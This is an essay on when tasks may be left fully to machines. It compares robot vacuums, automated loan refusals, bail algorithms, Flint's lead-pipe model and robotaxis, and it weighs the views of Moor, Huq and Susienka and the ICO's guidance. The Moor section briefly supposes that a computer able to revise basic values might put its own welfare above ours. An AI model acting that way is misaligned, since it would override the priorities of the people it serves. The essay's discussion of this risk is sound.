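# When Is It Permissible to Leave the Human Out of a Task? From Robot Vacuums to Automated Decisions

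## The robot vacuum, the refused loan and the question they raise

Automation means having a machine do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. For most of its history, it replaced physical work in mills, mines and factories. Computers have since extended it to a wide range of mental work. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives examples that include recommending a restaurant, declining a credit card, refusing bail and identifying a target for a weapon.

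People do not object to all of this equally. For *Responsible Automation* (2024), psychologists in Munich asked 122 people in German-speaking countries which task machines should definitely take over, and cleaning and tidying up came top. Care work and other dealings between people topped the list of tasks to keep in human hands, which also included decision-making. The psychologists recruited largely through university mailing lists and social media, so the sample does not represent the public, but the pattern is familiar. Its justification is much less clear. A robot vacuum cleaner and a bank's lending software can both run without anyone watching or giving the go-ahead. If using the vacuum wrongs no one, why might using the software wrong someone?

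### Who does what when a robot cleans a floor

In most tasks, a person can be involved in some parts and not others, although "leaving out the human" suggests all or nothing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. There is also a stage before these four, when somebody wants the task done and sets the terms, and one after them, when somebody notices whether it went well.

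The goal comes entirely from a person, who wants a clean floor and uses an app to choose when the robot vacuum runs and where it should not go, such as the corner with the dog's bowl. The Romo, a $2,000 model from the Chinese manufacturer DJI, works unattended most of the time, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026). Its software uses images from its sensors to steer around obstacles and to tell a kitchen from a bedroom. The more advanced models that Bendel describes in *LADYBIRD* (2017) scan a whole flat, cover every part of it, register how dirty each part is and drive back to the charger. The machine therefore selects the route, the order of the rooms and when to stop. If the owner later finds crumbs under the table, they send the robot out again or fetch a broom.

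A robot vacuum does the pushing, the steering and most of the looking that a person would otherwise do. A person still sets the goal and judges the result, and whoever judges the result also lives with any dirt the vacuum misses.

Even so, the stages left to people may feel different once the middle ones are automated. As Parasuraman and colleagues put it, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". *Responsible Automation* reports a laboratory test of this with 57 people. Each participant was told to imagine that guests were coming and given ten minutes to clean a marked area strewn with hair, stones and dust. Thirty used an ordinary vacuum and 27 used a robot. On average they estimated that 84% of the dirt had gone, with no significant difference between the two groups. But the robot's users felt far less responsible for the outcome and were somewhat less satisfied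 with it (5.78 on a seven-point scale, against 6.33). People who had used the ordinary vacuum tended to feel more responsible the cleaner they thought the floor was, but there was no such connection among the robot's users.

This finding is notable because the task is so harmless, though the set-up may exaggerate it. The robot's users stood outside the marked area and did not step in while it ran, even to move an obstacle, as they could at home.

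### Who does what when software refuses a loan

An automated loan refusal goes through the same stages but involves different people. Long before anyone applies, the lender's staff decide what the system is for. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, points out that a bank may prefer a system that rarely accepts a bad borrower over the most accurate one, even if it also turns away some good borrowers. People at the bank choose which mistakes matter more, and they make that choice once for all applicants.

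A loan applicant fills in a form. The software collects a credit report, works out a score, compares it with a threshold and sends a refusal. The philosopher Trystan Goetze considers a simple version of this case in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA. Many clerks have done little more than read a number off a screen, and Goetze remarks that the procedure could be much the same if a clerk carried it out.

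The larger difference is how easy a mistake is to notice once the task is done. Anyone can see the crumbs a robot vacuum missed. But an applicant who is wrongly refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it, so the lender learns about the bad borrowers it accepted and almost nothing about the good ones it rejected. The applicant may suspect a mistake, but needs the reasons for the refusal to show it.

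In September 2025 the data protection authority in Hamburg announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose algorithms had rejected credit card applications. The applicants had good credit standing and no human had overseen the decisions, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025). When applicants asked for an explanation, the company sent boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe*. The authority fined the company for failing to explain the decisions, not simply for using a machine. Still, no person had a real part in either making the decisions or checking them afterwards.

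Three terms help distinguish such cases. An automated decision is a machine's selection of one course of action among several, whether or not a person checks it. By this definition, a robot vacuum makes hundreds of automated decisions in an afternoon. A solely automated decision is one that takes effect without meaningful human involvement. Human review means that a person checks a machine's decision and has the authority to change it.

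The second definition depends mostly on the word "meaningful", which the British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has tried to define. Its draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, interprets new rules that took effect that February. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these rules replaced a general ban on significant solely automated decisions, which had exceptions, with permission subject to safeguards. The ICO considers human involvement meaningful only if someone considers the individual case before the decision takes effect, understands the system and its limits, takes the relevant facts into account and has the discretion to change the outcome. Spot checks are not enough, because they will miss some people's cases. Typing in the data does not count, and neither does designing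 the system, because that happens long before any particular person's case arises.

Two of the ICO's examples show the difference between a decision made by a person and one that is solely automated. In the first, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a personnel manager looks at the record and decides to issue a warning, so a person has made the decision. In the second, a bank's software raises or withholds a customer's credit limit, and staff look at the case only if the customer complains. This decision is solely automated, even though human review is available later.

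The ICO defines a decision more narrowly than the broad definition above. It excludes cases where a machine only applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as a shop's terminal declining a type of card the shop does not take, because in its view a human made that decision. Software that makes its own evaluation of a would-be tenant, based on letting history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour, does make a decision under this definition. The ICO gives the automatic refusal of credit online as one example of a decision that significantly affects someone's life.

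### What people hold against robot vacuums

People have raised at least three quite different complaints about the robot vacuum, so it would be hasty to treat it as the unproblematic case.

Nicholas Carr, who writes about how technology affects its users, points out in *The Glass Cage* that the Roomba, an early robot vacuum, treats a cricket and a ball of dust alike. Carr concedes that plenty of people would also run the cricket over, but others would stop, pick it up and carry it to the door. When we leave the vacuuming to the machine, he concludes, "we cede to it the power to make moral choices on our behalf."

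How much a cricket's death matters depends partly on whether crickets can suffer, and the evidence has shifted a little in Carr's favour. In *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, biologists applied painful heat, a harmless touch or nothing to one antenna and recorded, under blinded conditions, how the insects groomed themselves afterwards. They took the results as a sign of pain-like states. Thomas White, one of the team, concludes in Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?* that if crickets can have better and worse lives, people should take that into account.

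Oliver Bendel, who works on machine ethics in Switzerland, treated the problem as one of engineering. His LADYBIRD is a design for a robot vacuum that spares ladybirds and other welcome insects. The robot checks whether something lies in its path, whether it is an animal and, if so, how big it is, since the suction endangers a ladybird but not a cat. Colour sensors look for red or yellow and pattern recognition looks for spots. Image recognition then examines the whole object, because a scrap of pizza can also be red with spots. If the object is a ladybird, the robot stops and, where necessary, alerts the owner. In 2017 Bendel was planning a prototype with his students.

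Bendel did not expect everyone to share the moral assumptions in his design. Some people use the vacuum to get rid of spiders, so manufacturers could sell different machines to different customers, each behaving as its owner would. This partly addresses a worry in the dissertation *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making*, which compares such machines to a relative who makes medical choices for an incapacitated patient and who, as a proxy, should follow the patient's values. A machine that comes with only its maker's values may subject its users to paternalism they never agreed to.

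The privacy complaint is much better documented. In February 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his new Romo with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the digital token that proved he owned it. Lichtenberg reported in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (2026) that the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video from strangers' homes, switch on the microphones and compile floor plans. According to Popular Science, the robots' internet addresses also revealed their approximate locations. Azdoufal took the discovery to a news site, The Verge, instead of exploiting it. DJI maintains in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that its own staff had already found the flaw in late January, that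 updates have closed it and that it found no evidence of misuse. Even on the company's account, a stranger could have watched thousands of households through their vacuums' cameras.

The remaining complaint is that a household with a robot may need a cleaner for fewer hours. Automation typically means that fewer people produce the same output, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. The added wealth can create enough new demand to keep total employment up, but that is little comfort to a cleaner who loses a job.

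### The same-result test

A thought experiment, the same-result test, can help to sort these complaints. We imagine that a person and a machine would produce identical results, and ask whether any objection to the machine remains. An objection that disappears was about something the machine does badly or about the arrangements around it, which someone could in principle fix. One that remains may be about the absence of a person as such.

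The test works only if "results" includes everything that happens to everyone. For the vacuum, that means the state of the floor, what happens to the cricket, what data leaves the house over the internet and what the cleaner earns. If we compare only the floors, nearly every complaint will appear to survive the test.

The objection to the robot vacuum's cameras would disappear if the robot sent nothing out of the house. It would apply equally to a human cleaner who filmed every room and left the recordings where anyone could find them. The fear in the Romo case was that strangers could see into the living room, which seems a poor reason to object to leaving people out of the cleaning.

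Most of the complaint about work disappears in the same way if the cleaner finds another job, equally pleasant and equally well paid, before the robot arrives, because nobody is poorer. A cleaner who took pride in the work may still have lost something, but that loss concerns the worth of doing a task. It doesn't give the people who walk on the floor a reason to want a human to have swept it.

Carr's cricket is a harder case. If the owner would have run it over anyway, the robot doesn't change the result, and there is little to object to. But if the owner would have stopped, an ordinary robot kills a cricket that would have lived. Bendel's LADYBIRD is designed to prevent this. If a perfected version spared exactly the creatures its owner would have spared, would anything still be missing?

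Carr suggests that using a robot vacuum can mean ceding moral choices. When the cricket's life was in question, nobody considered it. One reader replied on Carr's blog that this is ordinary delegation and has nothing to do with technology, since a housekeeper might vacuum up the cricket too. The reply is right that people handed over such choices long before there were robots. But a housekeeper could have noticed the cricket and stopped, and the owner could have asked her to, or asked her afterwards why she hadn't.

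The cricket seems to lose nothing further. If it can suffer, it has an interest in staying out of the dust bin, but it has no view about whether anyone thought of it. Anything left of Carr's objection must therefore concern the owner, who used to watch for small creatures and now considers them only once, when choosing which model to buy. That may be a real loss, but it is a small one, and owners are surely entitled to accept it for themselves.

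To apply the test to the loan, we can suppose that the software refuses exactly the people a loan officer would have refused. Goetze thinks problems persist however good the system is at reaching the right decisions. An applicant facing an officer can mention something the form doesn't cover, such as being a student who qualifies for a special offer. She can also ask for reasons, dispute them and appeal to the officer's manager. These options matter partly for their results in the wide sense, and a bank could restore much of what they provide by employing people to hear complaints and correct mistakes. Susienka makes the bolder claim that an objection to automating decisions such as a judge's or a doctor's remains even if the system consistently reaches the same conclusions as human experts. If that is right, a person's absence can matter in itself; otherwise, every sound objection to automation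 is ultimately about what happens to people.

The two cases also differ over choices that people make in advance. Bendel is satisfied if the owner decides, when buying the machine, whether it will spare ladybirds. The ICO does not count the corresponding choice, which a bank's staff make when they design the system, as meaningful involvement in an individual loan decision. Both positions seem sensible, even though in each case a human chose the policy and a machine applied it. Several things could explain the difference. The owner is deciding about her own floor, while the bank is deciding about other people. A loan also matters more than a ladybird. Whether an object is a ladybird or a pizza crust has a correct answer, but how much risk to take on a borrower may not. Loan applicants can also ask for the reasons behind a decision.

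### Nine cases

The vacuum and the loan differ in all these ways at once, so comparing only these two cannot show which difference matters. In other cases, the differences do not occur together. An airbag acts when a life is at risk, and nobody wants a person to approve it first. A letter of condolence puts no one in danger, but many people would mind learning that a machine had written it.

| Case | What the machine does | What people do | Who bears a mistake |
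|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Picks a route and cleans | Set hours and no-go areas, inspect the floor | The owner, and the odd insect |
| Passenger lift | Answers calls, travels, opens the doors | Press a button, maintain the lift | Passengers |
| Airbag | Detects a crash and inflates | Design and test it beforehand | People in the car |
| Search for lead pipes | Ranks houses by the likelihood of lead | Dig, check and replace | Residents who drink the water |
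| Cancer scan | Flags suspicious images | Read the scan, tell the patient | The patient |
| Loan | Scores the applicant, accepts or refuses | Set the policy, perhaps hear complaints | The applicant |
| Welfare debt | Calculates a debt and demands payment | Perhaps check it, hear appeals | The claimant |
| Criminal sentence | Predicts reoffending or proposes a term | Pass sentence, unless the machine replaces the judge | The offender, and possibly the public |
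| Letter of condolence | Composes the words | Sign and send it | The bereaved reader |

Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have given five main answers to the question of when people may hand such tasks over completely. The first and simplest is that only results matter, so anyone may automate a task once a machine does it at least as well as a person would. The second is that it depends on how much the people affected stand to gain or lose, and on whether they chose to take the risk. The third is that a machine may apply a settled rule, but a person should decide when no rule settles the answer and someone has to weigh competing considerations. The fourth is that, at least for certain decisions, we owe the people affected a human who makes the decision and can answer for it. The fifth is that certain things are worth doing ourselves even when a machine would do them just as well.

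## The view that only results matter

The simplest of the five answers is that people may hand a task over completely once a machine does it at least as well as they would, because who or what does the task doesn't matter in itself. This answer applies consequentialism, the doctrine that only outcomes make an act right or wrong, to automation. It handles the easy cases easily. An airbag has a few hundredths of a second to inflate, so requiring someone to approve it first would kill people. Lift passengers want to reach the right floor safely, and an attendant adds little to that.

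Defenders of the view think that loans and prison sentences differ from lifts only in how well machines currently handle them. Their best argument appeals to the interests of the person affected. Suppose that software would catch a man's tumour and the radiologist would miss it. If the hospital doesn't use the software because it believes a human ought to read the scan, the man may die, and it is hard to imagine him agreeing that the principle was worth it. If more patients die when the radiologist is in charge, the hospital seems to have a duty, and not just permission, to let the software take over.

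### Moor's case for judging computers by their record

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, gave an early and unusually clear defence of this view. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) begins with the still common objection that computers don't decide anything, because people decide by using them. Moor thinks this confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a US president, but only one person at a time has the authority. A program that looks for possible courses of action, evaluates them and picks one has the ability to decide. It also has the power only if people give it that power. In the loan case, the software scores applicants, and the bank gives it power by acting on the scores.

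Moor cares about the word "decide" because handing over decisions means handing over control. People who call the computer a mere tool may not notice how much control they have given away.

Moor held that how well computers can make decisions is an empirical question. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that machines would handle the full range of human problems in the "visible future". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought significant further progress extremely unlikely. Moor replied to both sides that nobody had the evidence to say, and that the way to find out was to test computers on one kind of task after another. His refusal to settle the question in advance has held up far better than Dreyfus's forecast.

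What counts as evidence depends on the task. Some decisions have clear standards, so each decision or series of decisions is plainly right or wrong. If a gambler routinely picks winning horses, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Other decisions have fuzzy standards. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were "correct", so anyone assessing the professor has to look at the reasons given for them. Moor's example of a computer working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, an experimental program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules and could show a doctor why it requested information or how it reached a conclusion. Experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, though they sometimes disagreed with one another about the right treatment.

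Moor used this distinction against Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who argued that nobody should give computers the work of judges or psychiatrists. Weizenbaum accepted that a computer might reach correct decisions, but thought it would always reach them on a basis no human should accept. Moor compared the computer to a doctor from abroad, who may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone born there. Similarly, a program can identify the right treatment for an infection without ever having had one. Moor saw no reason in principle to call a computer incompetent if it supported its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

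There is a weakness here. MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its recommendations, so a doctor who checked them was checking the actual grounds. But a system can also compose a fluent justification that played no part in its decision. Moor thought that looking inside the machine was useful but not essential, because good enough performance would show competence on its own. That is reasonable for horse races. Where the reasons are most of the evidence, it matters a great deal whether they are the real ones. (Some philosophers think that fuzzy standards call for a human in any case, which is a separate argument.)

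Moor then rejects three rules that would keep people in charge. One is that computers should never make a decision that humans want to make. He agrees that it would be pointlessly intrusive for a computer to choose which shoe you put on first. But if computers could save many lives by choosing medical treatments, saving those lives might matter more than people's wish to choose for themselves. Another rule is that computers should never make a decision that humans make more competently. Moor points out that some work is so dull or dangerous that we should accept a slightly worse job to spare people from it. Owners of robot vacuums make the same trade when they put up with a few crumbs. So the view doesn't require a machine to do a task at least as well as a person, as long as we count the work's effects on the worker.

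The last rule is that people should always be able to override the computer. Moor asks us to imagine that computers drive far more safely than people and that the accident rate soars whenever passengers take over. He thinks there would then be a persuasive moral argument against letting them do so.

Moor accepts only one permanent limit, which is that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or their order of priority. We judge every other decision by these values and have nothing further by which to judge the values themselves. A computer that could revise them might put its own welfare above ours. Moor thinks this limit would exclude very little, since people rarely change their basic values.

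Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that the limit is impossible to keep because values are intertwined in the decisions computers make. This is plausible, since every refusal by the bank's software reflects a balance between turning away good borrowers and accepting bad ones, whether or not anyone chose that balance.

Moor could answer that the bank's staff chose the balance and the software merely applied it. That answer works when people have considered the trade-off, but it works less well for a self-driving car, whose software constantly trades a passenger's time against a small risk to a cyclist, in more situations than any engineer listed beforehand. Moor's limit covers priorities as well as values, so if we read it strictly, it forbids much of what he wanted to allow. A looser version seems more defensible. It would require people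 to decide the priorities they can foresee and have someone keep checking which priorities the machine is acting on. This is close to the "continuing responsibility" that Moor assigns to people at the end of his paper.

### Comparing people and machines fairly

Moor wanted people to ask what exactly a computer with the power to decide is competent at, and how anyone has demonstrated that competence. He thought "the computer says so" should not count as a reason by itself. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided to lay off 20% of the staff, when it had only listed the 20% with the least seniority.

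Demonstrating that an algorithm gets better results than a person is harder than it sounds, as the best-known comparison shows. In many American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant or keep them in jail, based on a prediction of what they would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to make this prediction, drawing on records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013. When the algorithm would have released someone the judge detained, there was no outcome to check, because nobody knows how that person would have behaved outside jail.

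The economists got round this problem by using the differences between judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others. The economists took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and had the algorithm pick the riskiest of them to detain until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. They could then compare the algorithm's extra detentions with the stricter judge's. In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The economists used "crime" mostly to mean failing to return to court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

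These effects are large, but they come from a simulation in which everyone else behaves as before. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, is sympathetic to machine decisions but doubts this example. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that the benefit depends on how the rest of the criminal justice system responds to a more accurate tool, and that officials might not use it to jail fewer people.

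Evidence from actual use is now available for driving. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The researchers work for Waymo, which runs the cars, but they took its crash data from reports required by US regulators. They compared these with police crash records and official mileage data for human drivers, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. Up to January 2025, the robotaxis had a 96% lower rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common.

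The cars have driven too few miles to show much about deaths, since little more than one person dies on United States roads per 100 million miles driven. For injuries, though, the comparison strongly favors the machine, a situation Moor could only imagine in 1979. On the results view, a city that kept such cars off its streets because it wanted humans at the wheel would be choosing to have more people hurt.

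### Flint and the duty to automate

Setting aside a good machine can do harm, as happened in Flint, Michigan. In 2014 a state-appointed emergency manager switched the city to river water without proper corrosion control, and lead from old pipes leached into the drinking water. Replacing the pipes would have been straightforward if anyone had known where they were, but almost half the entries in many of the city's records were wrong.

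Volunteer computer scientists built a model that estimated the chance of lead at each address, mainly from the age, value and location of the house. Crews had been digging where they expected lead, which skewed the data, so the scientists asked for cheaper test holes elsewhere and added the results to the model. According to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), crews inspected 8,833 homes through 2017 and replaced the pipes at 6,228 of them, a hit rate of about 70%.

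In 2018 a new contractor, the engineering firm AECOM, discarded the model's predictions. The mayor, Karen Weaver, also wanted crews to work in every ward and to dig at every house on the blocks they selected. By mid-December the crews had checked 10,531 properties and found lead pipes at 1,567, or 15%.

Part of that fall was unavoidable, because crews had already dealt with many of the worst areas and there was less lead in the city than people had first thought. The choice of where to dig is harder to excuse. Between January and August 2018, crews dug at 163 homes in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead, and found it at 156. In the Second Ward they dug at 1,220 homes and found it at 46.

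Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, worked out what this did to the cost. Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a pipe and $3,000 for a hole that revealed nothing to replace. If *r* is the hit rate, replacing *N* pipes costs

5,000*N* + 3,000*N*(1/*r* − 1) dollars.

For 100 pipes, that comes to about $629,000 at a hit rate of 70% and $2.2 million at 15%. Webb and his co-authors helped build the model, so they had a stake in the answer, but the excavation records were public and the arithmetic is easy to check.

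Huq mentions Flint as a city that went back to human decisions under community pressure and found far fewer bad pipes. But the contractor started afresh and politicians wanted digging everywhere; no experienced engineer with a better feel for pipes took over from the model. Weaver recalled residents complaining, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine." AECOM's project manager thought people would never trust a computer model that told them their pipes were safe. Other residents were angry that the city had dropped the model. Water Online (2019) reported that one of them, Arthur Woodson, told a council meeting, "They should've been using the model."

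So the pressure was mainly for fairness between neighbours and for certainty, and a defender of the results view can count both as benefits. A family benefits from learning that its pipes are copper, but that benefit has to be weighed against the harm to a family across town that drinks leaded water for another year. On that comparison, it is hard to justify what Flint did in 2018.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, was suing over the replacement programme, and NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri* records a February 2019 change to the settlement that required the city to use a more efficient way of finding the pipes. Flint returned to the model, and Webb and colleagues report that hit rates nearly recovered. By July 2025 crews had excavated more than 28,000 properties and replaced nearly 11,000 lines, according to the State of Michigan's *Flint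 water system marks ninth year of compliance* (2025). Most of the excavations found no lead, so many wary households eventually got their inspection. The City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone* announced that the last active lead line was removed in 2026. The model could mostly change the order of the digging, and therefore which families waited.

This is about as strong a case for a duty to automate as anyone is likely to find. People could check the evidence that the machine was better at this task in this city. The people who ran the programme still set its priorities, and could have told it to favour homes with small children. Most importantly, the people who chose not to use it were not the ones harmed by that choice. A homeowner who prefers to sweep the floor badly by hand harms nobody else and has no duty to buy a robot, but a city spending public money on other people's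 drinking water is much less free to refuse a better method.

Where any of those conditions fails, the duty is weaker. A simulation about bail in New York does not oblige a court in Ohio to use the same software. A good safety record for robotaxis also does not show that it is wrong for people to drive. The pleasure and freedom of driving are results too, although on Moor's reasoning enough deaths could outweigh them.

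### When the mistakes fall on one group

A lower error rate can hide a serious problem. In an invented example, an agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a year. Its clerks get 8% wrong, and their mistakes are spread evenly among claimants. A machine would get 5% wrong, but 300 of its 500 mistakes would fall on one group of 1,000 claimants, perhaps people with irregular earnings.

| Invented example | Clerks' mistakes | Machine's mistakes |
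|---|---|---|
| Group of 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 300 (30%) |
| Other 9,000 claimants | 720 (8%) | 200 (2.2%) |
| All 10,000 claimants | 800 (8%) | 500 (5%) |

If only the total matters, the agency should switch, because it would make 300 fewer mistakes. Yet the chance of a wrong decision for members of the small group would rise from one in twelve to almost one in three, and better decisions on other people's claims would be little comfort to them.

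Defenders of the results view can reject the switch by treating the distribution of mistakes as one of the results. For example, they can give more weight to mistakes that affect people who are already badly off. The machine adds 220 mistakes inside the group and removes 520 outside it, so the switch makes the results worse overall if a mistake inside the group counts more than about 2.4 times as much as one outside (520 divided by 220). That weight doesn't seem excessive if the claimants with irregular earnings are also the poorest and a wrongly refused payment means losing their home.

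Another approach is to require that no group do worse than it did with the clerks. The agency could then leave the group's 1,000 claims with the clerks and give the machine the other 9,000. If the clerks stayed as accurate as before, there would be 280 mistakes in all, fewer than under either system alone. But the agency would need to know in advance who belongs to the group, and if the group is a race or a religion, sorting people that way may be unlawful or offensive. Fixing the machine would be better still, if that is possible.

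Huq agrees that mistakes that track and reinforce social hierarchies are a serious concern. He thinks that accuracy is the wrong way to look at them, and that going back to humans does not solve the problem, because human mistakes can cluster in the same way and be more numerous. Whether he is right about a given agency depends on how its clerks' mistakes are distributed. In the invented case the clerks erred evenly, so going back to them would help the group. If 400 of their 800 mistakes had fallen on the same 1,000 people, the machine would have been an improvement for everyone. An agency can tell which situation it is in only if it measures its clerks' mistakes as well as the machine's.

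Fairness can also be measured in more than one way, such as by the share of eligible claimants in each group whom the agency wrongly refuses, or by the share of refusals in each group that are wrong. When eligibility is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect system generally can't equalise every such measure at once, so somebody has to choose which inequality matters more. Huq notes that researchers have proved such limits for the tools used in bail decisions.

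Considering how mistakes are distributed makes the results view more humane but less simple. A test alone can no longer settle whether a computer does a task "at least as well" as a person. It can show 300 mistakes in one group and 200 in another, but not how much weight each group's mistakes should get. Those weights are priorities among values, which Moor reserved for people and Johnson thinks computers inevitably take on.

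### Huq's four grounds for a human decision

Perhaps people are owed a human decision even where a machine would do better by any sensible measure. European data protection law contains a similar right, and Huq asks whether anything could justify it. He considers only state decisions that are numerous and similar enough for a machine to learn from past cases, such as welfare and bail decisions. Because people are already involved in designing every such machine, he interprets the right as requiring a person to step in after the machine has dealt with a particular case.

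Huq considers four grounds for a right to a human decision, beginning with accuracy. Such a right would make sense if humans were more accurate, but he thinks the evidence often favours machines for tasks that either could do.

The interests of the person affected seem a more promising reason to keep a human involved, since she may want to take part in the decision for its own sake. Huq replies that the law seldom protects a bare interest in taking part, and he doubts that human officials reliably treat people with more dignity. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to have a hurried stranger look over her failings, and might prefer a machine that does not judge her. She may hope for mercy, but mercy is by its nature not something she has a right to.

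She may also know something that the machine doesn't. Huq takes this seriously because of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance when an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only because one conscientious official looked into it. A right to a human decision seems suited to cases like hers, but Huq points out that some people whom the machine had correctly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, would appeal as well. An official who can't reliably tell the two groups apart will help some people who deserve it and some who don't, and money that goes to the wrong claimant may not reach the right one. Huq also cites evidence that human overrides tend to add errors, and he would rather spend the effort on repairing the system that failed Taylor.

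His reply is strongest when the law lists exactly which facts count, because an unexpected fact then cannot change the answer. It is weaker in Taylor's case. The machine had a fact wrong, and she was well placed to correct it without needing an exception to the rules. An agency that cares only about accuracy has good reason to make such corrections easy, whether or not it calls them a right.

The third ground is that a state should have reasons for its decisions and treat people as individuals, whatever the outcome. Huq observes that officials make many decisions without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a machine's designers build their reasons into it beforehand. Human officials also generalise, so they too can fail to treat people as individuals.

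Huq does concede that the type of evidence matters when deciding guilt and blame. He uses an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which your laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has evidence that would have been different if the screen had been red. You, in another room, can rely only on the odds, which would have been the same either way. If a court punished people on odds like these, their actions would not affect their punishment, so the threat of it would not deter them. Huq thinks this matters for findings about the past, but most of the machine decisions that concern him are predictions.

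Finally, requiring a human might benefit society at large by slowing the spread of lethal drones, guarding against blind faith in computers or limiting the power that large organisations gain from their data. Huq shares some of these concerns, but doubts that individuals, each deciding whether to appeal, are the right people to address them. He prefers audits or measures aimed directly at concentrated power.

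Huq concludes that none of the four justifies a general right. He tentatively proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the ordinary performance standards of its industry. It should also comply with the law on due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves open what that would involve. Under this right, Catherine Taylor could complain if the system was badly built, but not merely because a system had decided her case.

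Huq's conclusion is narrower than it may sound. He excludes decisions with an ethical component, which he thought in 2020 that machines could not make for the foreseeable future. Courts make many such decisions. He also argues only against a general right, so a particular kind of decision might still need a person. And he relies a good deal on what the law currently allows, when the question is what it should allow. Officials who give no reasons, for example, may be treating people badly even if the law permits it.

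### If the results were identical

Most of these replies offer a better way to get whatever you hoped to get from a human decision. They are persuasive if a human decision is valuable only for its results. When someone wants a human decision for reasons other than its results, Huq says the wish "might seem little more than an aesthetic preference". He expects our children to see what we find dehumanising as sensible and mundane.

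In the same-result test, a machine gives defendants exactly the sentences a good judge would have given, with the same reasons, the same chance to speak and the same appeals. If only results matter, no one has grounds to object. Susienka thinks an objection remains because, where someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for that person requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision.

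If defenders of the results view count "a person decided" as one more result, the view no longer excludes anything, because any objection could be counted the same way. It would be more honest for them to say that Susienka is mistaken and that our unease comes from long experience of machines that got things wrong. That may well explain the unease about robotaxis, but it is less convincing for the letter of condolence, where nobody was worried about errors. If a widow treasures a letter and never finds out that a machine composed it, a consistent defender of the view has to say that she has lost nothing.

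## The view that it depends on how much is at stake, and for whom

According to the second of the five answers, people may leave a task entirely to a machine if little is at stake, or if those who stand to lose have agreed to it, but otherwise a person should be involved. A robot vacuum may seem harmless simply because so little depends on it. If it cleans badly, the owner finds crumbs under the table, and she chose the machine for her own floor. A loan refusal, by contrast, can stop someone from buying a home or saving a business, and the applicant had no say in whether the bank used software.

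Defenders of the results view also care about stakes, but they think higher stakes only make each mistake worse. Once a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person, they see no need to involve the person. The stakes view is stricter, because its defenders want a person involved in serious cases even when the machine has the better record.

### How much, and whose

The view combines two questions, and the answers don't always go together.

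| | Whoever chose the machine bears the stakes | Someone else bears them |
|---|---|---|
| Small stakes | Robot vacuum | Letter of condolence |
| Large stakes | Implanted defibrillator | Loan, welfare debt, criminal sentence |

The view easily handles the robot vacuum, where little is at stake and only for the owner, and the loan decision, where much is at stake for someone else. It runs into problems when much is at stake but only for the person using the system, or when little is at stake but for other people.

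Even the size of the stakes is hard to judge. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare lending with predictions of reoffending and call the harm of a wrongly strict sentence "qualitatively different" from that of a refused loan. But a €300 loan for a washing machine may matter more to one applicant than a mortgage does to another. Being accepted can also harm an applicant. As Sargeant and colleagues point out, a borrower whom the lender wrongly accepts may later default.

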